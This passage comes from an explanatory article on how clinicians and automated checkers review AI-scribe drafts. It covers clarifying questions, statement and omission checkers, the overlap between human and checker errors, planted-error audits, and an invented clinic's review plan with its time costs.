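Both AI-assisted methods scored better than writing from scratch for accuracy, completeness and safety. The answers written from scratch were only about a quarter as long, so they had less room for useful detail, and the raters could probably guess which answers were written without AI.

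The doctors who edited directly left more than three quarters of the drafts unchanged, after an average of about 21 seconds each. A draft of roughly 60 words takes 15 seconds to read, which leaves about six seconds to consider it. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong", so an easier way to edit would not have changed his decision.

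The questions were general, so nobody had to check a draft against a patient's record. Doctors reviewing real messages often have to, and the study can't show which method best helps them do it.

### Asking the clinician about gaps

Software can also ask the clinician for missing information. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that drafts a note, asks a question of at most 20 words about an important gap, and updates the note with the answer.

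The researchers first examined why AI drafts for 3,000 real primary care visits lacked facts that appeared in reference notes based on the EHR. An AI model attributed 33% of the missing facts to information that existed only in the EHR, and 32% to things a recording can't capture, such as examination findings that nobody said aloud. It attributed only 15% to the drafting software leaving out something that was in the transcript. Cohen and colleagues estimate that short questions to the clinician could plausibly recover about 47% of the missing facts.

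In the test, the questions recovered far fewer than 47% of the missing facts. The notes contained 46.9% of the reference facts without any questions, 48.2% after one question and 48.8% after up to five. Recovering 47% of the missing facts would have raised this to about 72%.

The questions helped more with billing codes, where the accuracy score rose from 31.4 to 44.3 out of 100. Across both tasks, about 9% of the questions made the output worse. Many of these were about something already settled in the draft or transcript. In 40% of the harmful exchanges, the answer added nothing new, but the software still rewrote its output.

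An AI model standing in for the clinician answered all of these questions, with access to the reference facts and a limit of five words per answer. A real doctor might have forgotten the answer, or might reply "normal" to a question about an examination they had skipped. The study also did not measure how much work the questions would create. If each took ten seconds to read and answer, five questions would take 50 seconds, which is most of the minute that a scribe saves per visit on average.

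Yes-or-no questions and requests for a single fact produced nearly all of the gain for notes. A clinic that wants to try this method could therefore start with one simple question per visit.

### Software that checks the draft

Chung and colleagues built a checker that compares a hospital course summary with the patient's record. It splits the summary into single statements, searches the patient's notes for the most relevant facts, and uses a language model to judge whether those facts support each statement. According to one summary, doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock, but the checker found notes that recorded a procedure as the reason.

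Fox and colleagues report that the published version of the checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries. In the earlier preprint, the checker reached 92.7%, while the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. The researchers compared the checker with the majority view of three clinicians, which is a steadier standard than one colleague's opinion, so its higher agreement doesn't show that it is better than a clinician.

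Agreement between a checker and clinicians can also be high because the record supports most of the statements. In a sample summary, the checker judged that the record supported 27 of 30 statements. If clinicians agreed with all 30 verdicts, a checker that approved every statement would still match them 90% of the time. When at least one clinician thought a statement in an AI summary was unsupported, the clinicians agreed with each other only about a third of the time, so there was no firm standard for the statements where a checker would be most useful.

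The test used notes on 100 patients from one Boston hospital, written between 2001 and 2012, according to *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). The checker also treats everything in the record as true, so if earlier notes repeat a false medication entry, it will count those notes as support for the entry. It doesn't check for omissions.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion to the audit of three scribes, explains why omissions are hard for software to find. A model can compare a false statement with the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no text in the note to compare. The researchers removed one known fact from each of 293 test notes, then had LLM checkers review these and 112 intact notes. Two of the checkers flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also flagged 32% of the intact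 notes.

The researchers tried different instructions, asked the models eight times instead of once, and had another program rewrite the instructions. These conventional fixes mostly changed how often the checkers flagged notes and had little effect on how well they separated faulty notes from good ones.

The checkers did better when the researchers had them first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version, which made the list without seeing the note, flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of intact notes, and it named the missing fact. A cheaper version that did both steps in a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions failed when the note still stated the fact elsewhere.

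Even the more sensitive version of the checker missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. The researchers also found that the alarm thresholds from their test notes didn't transfer to notes by commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to adjust the checker to its own notes. A list of facts from the transcript also can't include anything that nobody said. In the visits that Cohen and colleagues examined, about 65% of the missing facts were only in the EHR or were findings nobody had said aloud.

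Reviewers may not share the software's weakness at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in the messaging simulation caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions, and a similar share of other errors. It might make sense for software to verify the statements in a draft while the clinician concentrates on what is missing. *Artificial Authority*, a review article, describes a checker that assessed a record summary in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician, so software is fast enough to check every draft.

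### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors, and the clinician misses 70 and the checker misses 30. If their misses are independent, both miss 21 errors (70% × 30%). If the clinician misses every error that the checker misses, 30 remain, and the clinician's review catches nothing beyond what the checker caught. If they miss entirely different errors, none remain.

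The checker would probably do worse on omissions. If it misses 63% of them, as the more sensitive version did in the test, the checker and the clinician would both miss 44 out of 100 omissions if their misses are independent, and 63 if their misses overlap as much as possible.

These figures assume that the clinician acts on every correct warning. In the first example, if the clinician and the checker miss errors independently, the checker finds 49 errors that the clinician missed. If the clinician wrongly dismisses one in five of those warnings, about 31 errors remain instead of 21. Clinicians who see many false alarms are more likely to dismiss correct warnings.

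*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that health systems measure how much an AI tool's errors overlap with clinicians' errors before adopting the tool. The clinician and the AI judge the same cases separately, and assessors count how often only the clinician, only the AI, or both are wrong. The proposal concerns diagnosis, but a hospital could use the same method for checking notes.

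In a worked example from Amoei and colleagues, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a site set a limit on this rate in advance, such as 1.2 times the rate expected by chance.

Few clinics could run this audit on ordinary cases. At the error rates in the example, even a clinician and an AI with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Planting errors in drafts would make an audit of note review more practical, because every test case would contain an error. If 42 of 200 planted errors (21%) got past both the clinician and the checker, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 27%, which would rule out the 30% expected if their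 misses overlapped as much as possible.

The choice of checker also affects how much its errors overlap with the scribe's. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which AI models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from one another's. A checker that uses the same model as the scribe could therefore share many of the scribe's weaknesses. In the *VeriFact* preprint, the same model wrote the summaries and checked them.

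Reviews can also stop being independent when one reviewer sees the other's answer. In 58 cases from a randomised trial, an AI model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. It therefore seems wise to run the checker before the clinician edits the draft, and to hide its warnings until the clinician has finished reading.

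### Changing how reviewers work

A reminder to think again before signing is easy to add, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing, deliberately pausing to question one's first diagnosis, did not reduce diagnostic errors. In the more recent trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training, incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. Neither trial involved checking notes, but a pop-up reminder still gives a doctor no new information about the patient.

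Clinicians may find it more useful to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as Amoei and colleagues recommend for diagnosis. Before opening a draft note, a doctor could list the diagnosis, any change in medication and the next step. The doctor would then have specific facts to look for in the draft, similar to how the software lists facts before it checks for omissions. This idea needs testing with notes, and it won't work if doctors copy the list from the draft.

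**Protected review time** lets doctors check a draft without making the next patient wait. But a doctor who is running late will probably use the time to see patients, and a manager may see it as a gap in the schedule. Extra time also won't help a doctor recognise an error in a field they don't know.

**Closer review of high-risk content** means individually checking certain lines, such as those on drugs and allergies. Errors in this content were the largest group in the audit of three scribes but made up only 18% of the findings, so a doctor who checked nothing else would miss most of the errors. The closer check should supplement a full reading of the draft.

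**Planted test errors** let a clinic measure how often its doctors catch errors in everyday work. Someone adds a known error to a draft, and the software records whether the doctor corrects it. The software must restore the correct text before the note enters the record, or the test could harm a patient. Doctors should know that the clinic runs such tests, though they may then read more carefully than usual.

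Planting a convincing omission is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Small tests are also imprecise. If doctors catch 10 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 19% to 51%.

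**Sampling after sign-off** measures the errors that remain, provided the clinic uses blind re-review. The amount of work depends on whether the assessor was at the visit. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians at UC Davis took a median of 38 seconds to enter their ratings of a draft, but they were rating drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. An assessor who wasn't there may have to listen to a ten-minute recording.

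**Authority to switch off the tool** means that named people can pause it. Amoei and colleagues would also require them to order a new audit after any material update or sign of danger. This authority is of little use if the vendor doesn't announce updates, or if the clinic has booked too many patients to manage without the tool. Agreeing in advance on when to pause makes the decision easier.

### One clinic's review plan

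In an invented example, five doctors at a clinic each have 16 half-hour visits a day and use an AI scribe for all of them. They edit the drafts directly. The omission checker checks each draft before the doctor opens it, but shows its warnings only after the doctor has finished reading. The clinic keeps recordings until assessors have chosen and checked the week's sample. It doesn't use clarifying questions because the measured gain in notes was so small.

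| Step | Minutes per doctor per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| List the diagnosis, medication changes and next step before opening the draft | 4.0 | Assumed 15 seconds per note |
| Read the whole draft | 13.3 | Assumed 200 words per note, read at 240 words a minute |
| Check each drug, dose and allergy | 5.3 | Assumed 20 seconds per note |
| Respond to warnings about omissions | 1.4 | Estimated 1.9 warnings a day, assumed 45 seconds each |
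| Re-review eight signed notes a week across the clinic | 3.2 | Assumed ten minutes per note |
| Prepare and run 120 planted errors a year across the clinic | 1.0 | Assumed ten minutes per test |
| Monitor the results and software updates | 1.2 | Assumed 30 minutes a week for one person |
| **Total** | **29.4** | |

The number of warnings is based on the assumptions that 18% of drafts contain an omission, as in the UC Davis ratings, and that the checker performs as well as it did on the test notes. Slightly more than half of the warnings would then be correct. The total doesn't include the time needed to correct the drafts.

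If the doctors already read every draft in full, the plan adds about 16 minutes a day. That would use up the average saving in documentation time at the five US health systems. Frequent users there saved about 27 minutes, so a clinic with similar results would still save about 11 minutes.

The doctors sign 20,000 notes a year if each works 250 days. Suppose 5% of the drafts, or 1,000, contain a serious error and the doctors currently catch 30% of those errors, which leaves 700 in the signed notes. If the plan raised the catch rate to 50%, 500 would remain. The clinic would spend about 335 extra hours a year to correct 200 more serious errors, or roughly 1 hour 40 minutes per error.

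The increase to 50% is a guess, but the clinic could test it. With 120 planted errors a year, a measured catch rate of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 39%, and a measured rate of 50% would have an interval of about 41% to 59%. The clinic should plant some errors before it introduces the plan, to get a baseline.

One doctor can pause the scribe, and does so if assessors find a serious error in at least four of the 33 or so notes sampled for re-review in a month. If 3.5% of signed notes normally contain a serious error and the assessors find every one, chance alone would trigger a pause in about 3% of months. If an update tripled the error rate, the rule would trigger a pause in slightly less than half of months, so the clinic should also check an extra batch of notes after every update. Doctors have to write their own notes during a pause, which they can do only if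 the clinic hasn't filled the time the scribe saves with more appointments.
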